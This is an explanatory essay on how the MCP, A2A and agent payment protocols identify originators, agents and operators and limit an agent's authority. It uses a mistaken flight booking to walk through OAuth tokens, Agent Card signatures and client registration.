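# Accountability provisions in the 2025 protocols for AI agents: MCP, A2A and agent payments

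## What the protocols do and what accountability needs from them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf, such as by searching, editing files or placing orders. To act outside its own application, it has to exchange messages with software that other people wrote, and a protocol defines the format of those messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an AI application use external tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent give a task to another. Other protocols handle payments, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) of 2025 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

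The designers mainly wanted to save integration work. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), common protocols are meant to save businesses from building a separate connection for every pair of systems. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification, from 2025, lists four goals for agents, which are to discover each other's capabilities, agree on formats, manage shared tasks and exchange information securely. It does not list establishing afterwards who caused an action. Google's team knew about this gap. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025), which announced the protocol's move to the foundation, names agent identity and delegated authority among the topics for further standards that would complement A2A. So designers may have left a clause out of one specification because they expected another to cover it. Only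 a reading of the clauses can show whether another specification does.

### One flight through three protocols

Ana, in Berlin, tells her assistant agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday 16 October for under 400 euros. The assistant uses A2A to pass the task to another company's travel agent, which is also software. The travel agent calls an airline's booking server over MCP, and a payment follows. Ana ends up with a ticket for Saturday that cost 460 euros.

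Ana is the originator, the person whose instruction started the chain. Each request from one party to the next is a hop. Neither MCP nor A2A governs the first step, in which Ana types her instruction into the assistant's app, so the company that runs the assistant may hold the only copy of her exact words.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how the next hop works under version 1.0. The assistant fetches the travel agent's Agent Card, a file in which the agent declares its name, skills, address and the authentication it requires, and then sends its request in a message. Normally the travel agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state as the work proceeds: submitted, working, and finally completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause the task to ask for more input or for authentication. It returns the product of the work, here the ticket, as an "artifact".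 For a request that takes little work, the travel agent may reply with a single message instead of opening a task, which leaves no task identifier to cite later.

A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The assistant receives a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but nothing about the travel agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This protects the travel company's business, but it also means the assistant's operator cannot learn from the A2A messages alone that the next hop took place.

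In that next hop the travel agent is what MCP terms a host, an AI application that starts connections. A client inside the host talks to a server, which offers tools, meaning functions that the model can run. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes it, the client can first ask for the available tools with a `tools/list` request and then run one with `tools/call`. Under the 2026-07-28 version of MCP, the call that buys Ana's ticket might look like this (the tool and its arguments are invented, the other fields follow the specification):

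```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "book_flight",
   "arguments": {"from": "BER", "to": "LIS",
                 "date": "2026-10-17", "fare_eur": 460},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "travel-agent", "version": "3.2"}}}}
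```

The server returns either a finished result or a request for more input, such as confirmation of the price. If it requests input, the client repeats the original call with the answers attached, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. The body above contains neither Ana's name nor the figure of 400 euros. If the airline requires a login, the client sends a credential in a header alongside the body, and that credential may or may not be traceable to her.

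The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) outlines a purchase in which a shopping agent and a merchant's agent use A2A to agree on a product and a price, and AP2 supplies the authorization to pay. This authorization is a mandate, a signed statement of what the user has allowed an agent to buy. The buying side presents the mandate, the selling side asks for payment, and a payment provider charges the account and confirms. The example doesn't specify which agent pays or whose card it uses, because the payment protocols differ on this.

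### Versions and stewards

MCP names its versions by date. The date marks the last change that broke compatibility with older software, according to the Model Context Protocol versioning page, so the text can still receive compatible changes under the same name while it is the current version. Past versions are final. There have been five:

| MCP version | Some of what it contained or changed |
|---|---|
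| 2024-11-05 | First version; already recommended that a human be able to refuse a tool call |
| 2025-03-26 | Set out an authorization flow for connections over the web, as an optional part |
| 2025-06-18 | Structured tool outputs, OAuth-based authorization, and "elicitation", by which a server asks the user for something |
| 2025-11-25 | Long-running tasks, as an experimental feature |
| 2026-07-28 | No more sessions; every request stands alone. Tasks moved to an extension, and the built-in logging feature became deprecated |

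The entry for June 2025 is based on Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). According to the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the 2026 revision is the largest since launch. Under the 2025-11-25 version, a client opened a session over the web with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to carry. The 2026 revision removes the handshake and the identifier, and each request instead includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Anyone reading the airline's records can therefore no longer rely on a protocol-level session to group the travel agent's requests, although an application can create its own identifier and pass it along. The project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) targets 30 March 2027 for the next release.

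A2A uses ordinary version numbers. Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June 2025. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were fellow founders of the project. In August 2025 IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a competing design, merged into A2A. IBM's protocol is unrelated to the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which is also abbreviated ACP. Version 1.0 of A2A was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents it as the first stable specification.

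The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body launched in December 2025, is now the steward of both protocols. Anthropic donated MCP to it, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026. But the two remain separate specifications, and neither covers Ana's whole chain.

Old versions also stay in use. Ghumare points out that an A2A request without a version header counts as version 0.3, and an MCP server may support several versions at once. The database company pgEdge documents a server that handles all five versions. Anyone applying a clause to Ana's ticket therefore has to determine first which version each message used.

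### Tokens, scopes and signatures

Ana could give an agent her airline password, but then the agent could do everything she can do in her account. OAuth, a widely used standard, replaces the password with an access token, a credential that lets software use a service within stated limits. When the travel agent needs access to Ana's airline account, it sends her browser to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the airline. She logs in there and sees the permissions the agent is requesting, called scopes, perhaps one for reading bookings and one for making them. If she agrees, the authorization server returns a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for a token and then attaches the token to its requests. The booking server checks the token and should refuse any request that the scopes do not cover.

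Scopes tend to be coarse. An ordinary scope allows bookings in general rather than, say, one booking to Lisbon on Friday for under 400 euros, although OAuth extensions can express finer grants. A plain token also works for whoever holds it. Its presence in a request is good evidence that somebody obtained a grant, but rather weak evidence that Ana wanted this purchase.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed an exact text. The signer combines the text with the key, which nobody else should hold, to compute a short value, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value against the text. If someone changes 400 to 460 after Ana signs, the check fails. A valid signature does not show that Ana read the text or that nobody had stolen the key, and somebody still has to vouch for whose key it is. A2A 1.0 added signatures for Agent Cards, so that an assistant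 can check who issued the card it fetched, and AP2 uses them for mandates. In a dispute months later, a signed statement has an advantage over a token because an outsider with the public key can still check it. The token may have expired and may make sense only to the company that issued it.

### Four questions about the wrong ticket

An accountability property is a feature of an exchange that lets someone later establish who caused an action, under what permission, whether anyone could have stopped it, and what happened. Ana, the airline or a court might ask any of these four questions about the Saturday ticket.

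Originator identity means knowing whose instruction started an action. The airline's server received a call from software that gave its name as "travel-agent". That name may be enough for the airline to bill the travel company, but to tell a purchase that Ana requested from one that the travel agent made up, the airline needs something that connects the call to her.

Authorization scope concerns whether the party that acted was allowed to do what it did. The term is broader here than in OAuth and covers everything an agent is allowed to do, including a price limit that Ana gave in plain words. Suppose the assistant passed on "Lisbon, Friday" but dropped the limit, and the travel agent booked a flight above it. The travel agent exceeded Ana's permission but not the permission it had received. To establish this, an investigator has to know what permission arrived at each hop, which a valid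 token at the airline's end does not show.

Cancellation concerns whether anyone could have stopped the purchase, and until when. Ana might notice the word "Saturday" while the task is still running. Her cancel request then has to pass from the assistant to the travel agent and on to the booking server before the airline issues the ticket. If it gets only as far as the travel agent, the task is canceled but the ticket is still issued. Withdrawing the agent's permission to act in the future and getting the money back are both separate from cancellation.

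Logs should show what happened and in what order. Every company in the chain probably keeps records, but each uses its own identifiers and clock, which makes it hard to match the assistant's task with the travel agent's tool call and the charge on the card. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to guess from times and amounts, which could work for one ticket but would be hopeless for an agent that books thousands a day.

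A chain can have one of these properties and lack the rest. Complete logs that contain only the name "travel-agent 3.2" do not identify Ana, and a signed statement of her limit does not stop a purchase unless some party checks the statement first.

### What "required" means in a specification

Specifications like these use capitalized keywords to show how binding each provision is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY and OPTIONAL mark a free choice. The Model Context Protocol overview uses the definitions in BCP 14, an Internet standards document, under which the words have these meanings only when capitalized.

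The same overview lists its safety principles in lower case, including that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" has its everyday meaning and lacks the formal force of a MUST. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level, and that implementers SHOULD build consent flows into their own applications. The page on tools in version 2026-07-28 likewise states that there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the first version has the same sentence (Model Context Protocol, 2024). A travel agent that books flights with nobody watching therefore departs from a recommendation but still conforms to MCP.

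Four verdicts are enough to sort the clauses.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A MUST that binds every implementation of the role in question | A client states its protocol version in every request (MCP 2026-07-28) |
| Optional | The text defines a mechanism, and software can conform without it | A client gives its own name in every request, a SHOULD (MCP 2026-07-28) |
| Left to implementers | The text raises the need and defines no common mechanism | How an application asks the user to approve a tool call (MCP overview) |
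| Absent | The text has no clause on the matter | Which tools the other agent calls while it works on a task (A2A 1.0) |

"Optional" covers both mechanisms the specification recommends (SHOULD) and those it merely permits (MAY), so it helps to note which applies in each case. Two companies that both choose to use an optional mechanism can exchange the information without a private agreement. If a matter is "left to implementers", however, each company may build something sensible that the other's software cannot read.

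A MUST can also appear in an optional part of the specification. The Model Context Protocol draft specification requires all implementations to support the base protocol, versioning and the message patterns, and says they MAY add other components, including authorization, as the application needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) lists authorization as OPTIONAL in version 2025-03-26, and WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reports that it is still optional in version 2026-07-28. Servers that communicate over the web SHOULD follow the authorization rules, but servers that run as a local process on the user's machine SHOULD NOT, and take credentials from their environment instead.

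The optional authorization part contains many MUSTs. One concerns `iss`, a value that tells the client which authorization server a response came from, so that the client doesn't mistake one server for another. The release post for 2026-07-28 summarizes the rule as requiring clients to validate the value. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* gives a narrower rule, under which authorization servers SHOULD send the value and clients MUST validate it if it is present. The check is therefore certain to happen only if the builders implemented authorization, the authorization server followed the recommendation, and the client conforms.

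A2A has the same type of conditional duty. An agent need not offer push notifications, which are updates sent to a web address the client has registered. If it does offer them, it must include the credentials the client supplied for that address. A duty can also bind only one side. Under MCP 2026-07-28, every server MUST answer a request for its supported versions, capabilities and identity, but a client MAY omit this request.

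A rule that applies only if you implement a certain part of the protocol therefore counts as optional, even if it is written as a MUST. If the airline's booking server accepts calls over the web without any token, it departs from a SHOULD but still conforms, and none of the MUSTs about tokens applies to Ana's ticket.

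## Who is asking: identifying the originator, the agent and the software

When the airline looks into the Saturday ticket, its records may contain nothing about the buyer except "travel-agent 3.2", the name of a software product. Ana gave the instruction, one running copy of the travel agent acted on it, and the travel company and the airline each operated a server involved in the purchase. People use "the agent's identity" to refer to nearly all of these, but identifying each one requires separate evidence.

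The running copy, or agent instance, is the easiest to overlook. Thousands of copies of travel-agent 3.2 might run at once, each with its own conversation and perhaps its own settings. If a misleading web page led one of them to book the wrong day, the product's name and version wouldn't identify which copy it was.

| Identity | In MCP 2026-07-28 | In A2A 1.0 | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
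| Originator (Ana) | No field. A token may lead to her account | No field. A token may lead to her account | The authorization server, if she logged in |
| Agent instance | No field | No field | Nothing |
| Software product | `clientInfo`, and the identifier the client uses with OAuth | `name` and `version` in the Agent Card, for the agent being called only | Nothing for `clientInfo`. For the OAuth identifier it depends on how the client registered. For the card, a signature if there is one |
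| Operator of the server | No field. `serverInfo` names the server's software | `provider` in the Agent Card, which is optional | The server's TLS certificate, for its domain name only |

A web server presents its TLS certificate when a connection opens. The certificate shows that a certificate authority, an organization that browsers and other software trust for this purpose, checked who controls the domain name. Most certificates do not identify the company behind the domain. A2A 1.0 requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients validate the certificate.

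### Names that MCP software gives itself

Each MCP request has a metadata object called `_meta`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of version 2026-07-28, the server MUST reject a request whose `_meta` lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. The client's name and version go in a third field, `clientInfo`. Clients SHOULD include it on every request "unless specifically configured not to do so", and servers need not reject a request without it. Servers likewise SHOULD name themselves in the `serverInfo` field of every result.

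According to a note in the same document, the sender supplies these names itself, the protocol does not verify them, and they are intended for display, logging and debugging. Implementations SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions or change their behavior because of them. An airline that blocks a badly behaved client by name therefore goes against this recommendation, and the client's developer could get around the block by changing one line.

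Before this revision, the client had to name itself once, in the handshake that opened a session. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for developers who use the project's TypeScript software, describes `clientInfo` as "demoted to SHOULD", meaning that it is now recommended rather than required. A client that follows the recommendation names itself in every request, so a single log line is enough to show its name. But servers MUST NOT rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish who the client is, so if the travel agent leaves its name out of the call that buys the ticket, the server can't take the name from an earlier message.

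The Model Context Protocol release post is less precise on this point, describing each request as carrying the client's identity. Its sample request includes `clientInfo` but omits the two required fields from `_meta`, presumably to keep the example short. Someone who read only the post would think MCP identifies clients more firmly than it does.

Nothing in the protocol distinguishes one copy of travel-agent 3.2 from another. The request number (7 in the call that bought Ana's ticket) only has to differ from the numbers of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the same copy can use 7 again a minute later and another copy can use it at the same moment. The airline can tell the copies apart if they hold different credentials or connect from different network addresses. Otherwise, it has to ask the travel company.

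### What an access token reveals

Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users*, a vendor's guide, describes an MCP app inside an AI assistant as starting out anonymous, meaning that nothing in a tool call shows who is asking. The app can still provide a train timetable, but it can't show a user her past orders until she logs in. WorkOS describes the OAuth client in that login as the agent or the application that hosts it.

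Suppose Ana logged in to her airline account and approved the travel agent. The authorization server can then identify which account she used and which client she approved, and the token it issues can be traced to both. Some tokens are signed documents that list an account identifier and a client identifier, which the booking server can read directly. Others are random strings that the booking server has to look up with the authorization server. OAuth does not specify which kind to use.

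The token shows only that somebody with Ana's login approved this client at some point, perhaps months ago and for a different trip. It doesn't identify which copy of the travel agent is calling. An ordinary token also doesn't name the assistant that passed her request along, although some OAuth extensions let a token name several parties.

A token can also be issued without any user involved. In OAuth's client credentials flow, software logs in as itself, and an A2A Agent Card can declare that an agent accepts this flow. A travel company that sells tickets for many airlines may well connect to them this way. The airline can then trace the call to the travel company with some confidence, but the token contains no link to Ana.

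### Client registration and the link to a web address

The authorization server shows Ana the client's name when requesting her approval, so the source of that name matters. The server uses an identifier for each client, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists three ways to get one: pre-registration, Dynamic Client Registration and Client ID Metadata Documents.

With pre-registration, the travel company arranges an identifier with the airline before its agent makes any call. This probably gives the best evidence, since the two companies have dealt with each other and may have a contract, but it also takes the most work. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that offers its own identity service for agents, points out that for each partner and each agent, somebody has to register the client at the partner's authorization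 server, exchange a secret and manage it. A general-purpose assistant that may connect to any server its user picks can't do this in advance.

Dynamic Client Registration automates the process. The client sends the authorization server a description of itself, including a name, and gets back a new identifier. In the open form, anyone can send any description. A program written by a stranger could register as "Travel Agent", and Ana would see that name on the approval page. The identifiers are also hard to use afterwards, because they have meaning only at the authorization server that issued them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP stresses that a client's credentials stay bound to that server. One product can therefore have a different identifier at every airline, and often a new one for every installation.

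Client ID Metadata Documents use a web address as the identifier. The procedure has four steps:

1. The travel company publishes a small JSON file at an HTTPS address on its own domain, say `https://travel.example/agent.json`.
2. The travel agent gives that address to the airline's authorization server as its client identifier.
3. The authorization server fetches the file. Its `client_id` entry must match the address exactly.
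4. The authorization server asks Ana for approval, using the name in the file, and it can show her the domain too.

According to the proposal that added this method to MCP, "Trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration" (Model Context Protocol). A stranger can still write "Travel Agent" in a file, but can't publish that file on travel.example. The client also uses the same address at every airline, so an investigator with logs from two airlines can see that both dealt with the same client.

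Because the file is public, anyone can cite its address, so citing it doesn't prove who is calling. According to AGNTCY, the client authenticates with a private key whose public counterpart the file supplies, which ties the caller to the domain. This works well for an agent that runs on the travel company's own servers, but less well for an app on a million laptops, because a key copied to every user can't be kept secret. All of those copies also share one address, so the method identifies the product and its publisher but not the instance. To identify a legal person, somebody still has to find out who owned travel.example on the day of the purchase.

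The 2025-11-25 version of MCP marked the new method, which uses metadata documents, as SHOULD and Dynamic Client Registration as MAY (Model Context Protocol). Version 2026-07-28 keeps both keywords but deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which remains for compatibility with older software. Clients that support all the methods SHOULD try pre-registered details first. The standard for metadata documents is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. The new method is optional, like everything in the authorization part of MCP.

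### What an Agent Card contains

In A2A, an agent that accepts tasks MUST make an Agent Card available. The assistant can fetch the travel agent's card from a fixed address on the company's domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), find it in a catalog, or have it built into its configuration. Version 1.0 defines these fields:

| Field | Required | What the travel agent's card would hold |
|---|---|---|
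| `name`, `description` | Yes | Free text for people and other agents |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version, such as "3.2" |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Web addresses for requests, with the message format and A2A version for each, and optionally a `tenant` string for routing |
| `provider` | No | The name and website of the organization that provides the agent |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Whether it offers streaming, push notifications, extensions or a fuller card for logged-in clients |
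| `skills` | Yes | What it can do, each skill with an identifier, name, description and tags |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | The media types it accepts and returns |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | How callers have to authenticate |
| `signatures` | No | Signatures over the rest of the card |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | No | Links to documentation and a logo |

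The `provider field` matters most for accountability because it is the only one meant to name an organization that could answer for the agent. A2A requires an agent's card to describe the agent's skills, but `provider` is optional. If the card includes it, the organization's name and web address are both required, but the name is free text, and the card has no standard field for a company registration number or an address for complaints.

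The publisher chooses the `version` string, and the specification doesn't tie it to anything, so the travel company could replace the language model behind its agent and leave "3.2" in place. The card also describes a service, not a particular running copy of it. The `tenant` field only routes requests when several agents or customers share one address, and the protocol gives its value no meaning, so it doesn't identify a running copy either.

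An agent may also have more than one card. If it offers an extended card to logged-in clients, the contents MAY vary from client to client, and a client that receives the extended card SHOULD use it in place of the public one. An investigator who wants to know how the travel agent was described to Ana's assistant therefore needs the copy the assistant received, since the public card may be different.

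### How card signing works

The `signatures` field dates from version 0.3 of A2A, and version 1.0 settled how to produce and check its contents, as Ghumare explains. The difficulty is that two programs can write the same card in different ways, for example with the fields in another order or with extra spaces, and a digital signature covers exact bytes. So both sides first convert the card to one canonical form. To sign its card, the travel company

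1. removes fields that hold only default values, except required fields and optional fields that it set deliberately
2. leaves out the `signatures` field, which can't cover itself
3. sorts the remaining fields alphabetically, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers and text in a standard way, following the JSON Canonicalization Scheme
4. writes a short header with the signing algorithm and a key identifier (`kid`), and optionally the web address of a file with its public keys (`jku`)
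5. signs the header and the canonical card together with its private key, and adds the result to the card.

The specification's example of a card fragment comes out of step 3 like this:

```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]}
```

The canonical form keeps the empty description because that field is required, but omits the original's empty list of extensions. To check the signature, the assistant uses the public key's identifier to find the key, either at the `jku` address or in a store of keys it already trusts. It then rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if somebody changed the address where the assistant should send Ana's task.

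Cards MAY be signed, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but neither is required. Another version of this recommendation in the text is that clients SHOULD verify signatures "when present". Under the first wording, a client shouldn't trust an unsigned card, while under the second it has nothing to check. A client that does verify a signature MUST follow the specified steps and MUST NOT use expired or revoked keys.

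How much a valid signature proves depends on where the key came from. Microsoft (2026) says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", and the specification also says signatures can verify that a card comes from the claimed provider. Ghumare is more cautious, saying that signing protects the card's integrity but the client has to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. The cautious reading seems right, because a fraudster can write a card under the travel company's name, sign it with his own key and give the address of his own key file, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The check identifies the company only if the client has an independent reason to connect the key with the company, such as a key it stored earlier or a key file on a domain it knows to be the company's. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide,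 lists decisions that the protocol leaves to operators, including which issuers they accept and what happens when someone revokes a key.

TLS authenticates a connection, whereas a card's signature can still be verified after a client has stored the card or received it through a registry, according to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents. A stored copy could therefore serve as evidence later, but only about the card itself, and only if the public key is still available. A2A 1.0 has no signature field for messages or artifacts, so the signed card doesn't prove that the travel agent sent a particular reply or issued a particular ticket.

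A signed card also identifies only the agent that receives the task. Ana's assistant is the caller, so it needs no card unless it also accepts tasks from others, and Ana plays no part in the signing procedure. A successful check gives the assistant good evidence that it has reached the real travel agent, but it gives the travel agent no information about who is calling.

### How an A2A caller identifies itself

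A2A handles the caller's identity in the HTTP layer, not in the message content, according to the project's 2025 specification page (A2A Protocol). In practice, the assistant sends a credential in a header alongside the message. Version 1.0 keeps this arrangement.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that A2A treats remote agents as ordinary web applications so that companies can keep using their existing identity management. A new identity system for agents would have taken longer to build and would probably have had new security flaws. A2A's approach works well within one company, where a single login system covers both agents. But Ana's assistant and the travel agent belong to different companies, whose login systems may share nothing.

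Under A2A, the receiving agent MUST authenticate every request according to its declared requirements. Both security fields in the agent's card are optional, so an agent may declare no requirements, in which case it seems not to have to authenticate anything. A2A also doesn't specify what a credential must identify. It could identify Ana's account, the assistant's operator, or an access key that forty customers share.

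Keeping identity in the header also makes records harder to interpret. A2A messages have a sender field, `role`, but it has only two meaningful values, one for messages from client to server and one for replies. The client's value is `ROLE_USER`, even when the client is another company's software. Someone reading the stored history of Ana's task could easily take "user" to mean Ana, even though the assistant wrote those messages. The history doesn't include the header with the actual credential, so the travel company can match the credential to the messages only if it logged both.

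### The Secure Passport extension

A2A allows extensions, which add structured data to messages under a web address that serves as the extension's name. One of them, Secure Passport, lets a calling agent describe itself and its context. An unofficial guide from A2A Protocol happens to use a flight booking as its example. The message reads "Book a flight for me.", and the attached data has four fields:

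- `clientId` names the calling agent, here `a2a://orchestrator-agent.com`
- `sessionId` identifies the conversation
- `state` holds whatever context the caller wants to share, here a preference for prices in pounds and a Gold loyalty tier
- `signature` is the caller's digital signature.

This fills a fairly narrow part of the gap that card signing leaves, because the message itself now names the calling agent and supports the claim with a key. According to the Chinese edition of the A2A Protocol guide, the signature covers the `state` object. The request to book a flight and the session identifier are outside it. A valid signature would show that the assistant had vouched for Ana's loyalty tier, but not that it had asked for a ticket or specified Friday. No field identifies the originator. An implementer could put a user identifier into `state`, which is free-form, but the travel agent's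 developers would have to know to look for it there.

Secure Passport is sample code. The extension's web address points to a directory of Python examples in the A2A project's samples repository, and the core specification doesn't include it. Its own version number, 1.0.0, is easy to confuse with A2A 1.0. The guide's example uses a method name, `tasks/send`, and a way of labeling text that A2A 1.0 replaced, and its signature is a placeholder. A conforming A2A agent can ignore Secure Passport. An agent that uses it should treat the data as untrusted input because, according to AGNTCY, A2A's guide to extensions sets that rule for anything an outside party supplies.

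### What the airline can learn about Ana

The call that bought the Saturday ticket contained a route, a date and a fare. A real booking tool would also need a passenger's name, but that wouldn't establish who the originator is. The travel agent supplies the name as ordinary data, and the passenger might be someone else, such as Ana's mother if Ana is booking for her. What else the airline can establish depends on how the travel agent connected.

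| Connection to the booking server | What the airline can establish about the originator |
|---|---|
| No token | Nothing it can verify. The passenger's name and "travel-agent 3.2" are both claims by the caller |
| A token that the travel company obtained for itself | That the travel company made the call. The company may be able to say for whom |
| A token from Ana's login | Her airline account, and that someone using it approved the travel agent at some time |

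The payment might add a cardholder's name, and card networks have their own credentials for agents. All three connections are compatible with MCP 2026-07-28.

In the middle case, the airline can still reach Ana by working backwards. It asks the travel company which task led to the call. The travel company finds the task and the credential that came with it, which belongs to the assistant's operator. The operator finds Ana's account and, with luck, her original instruction. Businesses generally trace orders through intermediaries this way, and it may be good enough for one disputed ticket. But every company must have kept the link between the request it received and the request it sent, and be willing to search for it. Neither protocol requires companies to do either. With no token, the search may fail at the start, because any caller could use the name "travel-agent".

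Even a token from Ana's own login doesn't settle the dispute. She asked for a Friday flight, and the mistake happened somewhere between the assistant and the travel agent. But the token identifies her as the customer, so the airline may well conclude that she ordered a Saturday flight. An identified originator is easy to blame for what her agents did, which is a reason to identify the agents and their operators as well.

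### The privacy objection

Putting Ana's name, or a permanent identifier for her, in every message would show who is asking, but most recipients don't need to know. To find one flight, her travel agent might query ten airlines, and nine of them will sell her nothing. If each query identified her, all ten would learn where she wants to go and when. Companies that received the same identifier could combine what they know about her, and any of them could leak it. An agent looking for a clinic or a divorce lawyer would share much more sensitive information, possibly with companies Ana has never heard of. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers Ana in Berlin, also limits personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose.

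Parts of A2A 1.0 reflect the same concern. Agents SHOULD minimize the logging of personal information and offer users a way to request deletion, and logs MUST NOT include personal data "unless required and properly protected". The specification also warns that credentials sent inside A2A messages can be exposed to every agent along a chain. These clauses conflict somewhat with accountability, because an identifier can't help resolve a dispute a year later if every company has promptly deleted it.

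One reply is that the parties only need to know that somebody can identify Ana. The assistant's operator could create a random identifier for her task and send that along, and the airline would store it with the ticket. In a dispute, the airline or a court would present the identifier to the operator, who alone holds the table that connects it with Ana. Similarly, OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already lets a provider give each website a different identifier for the same person, so that the websites can't match their records.

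Designers must choose how widely to use each identifier. If Ana had a single permanent pseudonym, companies could still build a profile of her and often guess her name. If she had a different pseudonym for every recipient, companies couldn't combine their records, but an investigator would need help at each hop to do so. An identifier that lasts for one task and stays the same along the whole chain looks like a reasonable compromise, because it links the assistant's request to the ticket without linking this trip to the next one.

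The identifier would be useful only if the assistant's operator signed it along with some details of the task. Otherwise the travel agent could make one up or reuse an old one. The operator would also have to keep the table for long enough and be a company that a court can reach. If Ana runs the assistant on her own laptop, she is the operator and only she holds the table. Pseudonymous data can still count as personal data under EU law, and certainly does for whoever holds the table, so the identifier would reduce the legal duties but not remove them.

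Neither MCP 2026-07-28 nor A2A 1.0 defines such an identifier. MCP could carry one in `_meta` and A2A in message metadata, but two companies would have to agree privately on its name and meaning. The privacy objection is a reason to keep Ana's name out of nine airlines' logs, but hardly a reason to let the travel company leave its own name off its Agent Card.

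## What the agent is allowed to do: authorization scope

Suppose the airline has traced the call to the travel company and found that Ana logged in and approved the travel agent in September. It still doesn't know whether she allowed a Saturday ticket for 460 euros. MCP and A2A both express permission mainly through credentials, so whether the airline can find out depends on how much detail a credential can hold and what the receiving server has to check.

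### MCP's authorization flow

The authorization part of MCP specifies how a client without a token gets one. Here the travel agent is the client, and the airline runs both the booking server and the authorization server, although separate companies could run them. The table follows version 2026-07-28, as described on the Model Context Protocol authorization page and in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

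| Step | What happens | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | The travel agent calls without a token. The booking server answers with HTTP status 401, "unauthorized" | The 401 is a MUST. Naming the scopes the client needs is a SHOULD |
| 2. Discovery | The travel agent reads a metadata file that names the authorization server, then reads that server's own metadata | MUST, for both sides |
| 3. Registration | The travel agent obtains a client identifier | Having one is a MUST. Support for metadata documents is a SHOULD, for Dynamic Client Registration a MAY |
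| 4. Choice of scopes | The travel agent picks the scopes named in the refusal, or all those in the metadata file if the refusal named none | SHOULD |
| 5. Consent | The travel agent opens Ana's browser at the authorization server, where she approves. A one-time code comes back | The `resource` parameter and PKCE are MUSTs |
| 6. Token | The travel agent exchanges the code for an access token | Sending `resource` again is a MUST. A short lifetime for the token is a SHOULD |
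| 7. Call | The travel agent repeats its call with the token in a header, and the booking server checks the token | MUST, on every request |

The `resource` parameter contains the address of the booking server. PKCE uses a one-time secret. The client sends a scrambled form of it in step 5 and the secret itself in step 6, so somebody who intercepts the code can't exchange it. If the authorization server doesn't support PKCE, the client MUST stop.

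Ana decides in step 5, but the specification has few rules about what she sees there because it treats the authorization server's workings as out of scope. When a client identifies itself with a metadata document, the consent page MUST show the domain her browser will return to. No clause requires the page to explain what `bookings:write` would let the travel agent do. The rules are stricter for a proxy, an MCP server that connects clients to another company's service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a proxy's consent page MUST name the client and display the requested scopes.

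Every MUST in the table applies only if authorization is implemented. Authorization has been OPTIONAL in every version of MCP since 2025-03-26, including the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the November 2025 revision.

Local servers, which communicate with the client over standard input and output (stdio), SHOULD NOT use the flow and typically rely on a key in the machine's settings. If the travel company ran a local booking connector next to its agent with such a key from an airline, Ana would see no consent page and MCP would define no scopes. The key would carry whatever permissions the airline had given it.

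Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that servers MUST "implement proper access controls", whether or not they implement MCP's optional authorization. But the page doesn't define "proper", so it would be hard to show that a server had broken the rule. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes a May 2026 information sheet from the US National Security Agency, which found that MCP lacks a way to exchange role-based permissions (permissions attached to a job or function) when two systems connect. Two organizations can therefore both conform to MCP while enforcing incompatible access rules. I'd classify authorization scope as left to implementers.

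### A token for one server

The `resource` parameter lets the authorization server issue a token that works at only one server, which OAuth calls the token's audience. As WorkOS notes, the parameter has been mandatory in both the consent request and the token request since the June 2025 revision. The booking server MUST check that the token was issued for it. If the travel agent mistakenly sends Ana's airline token to a hotel's server, that server has to reject it.

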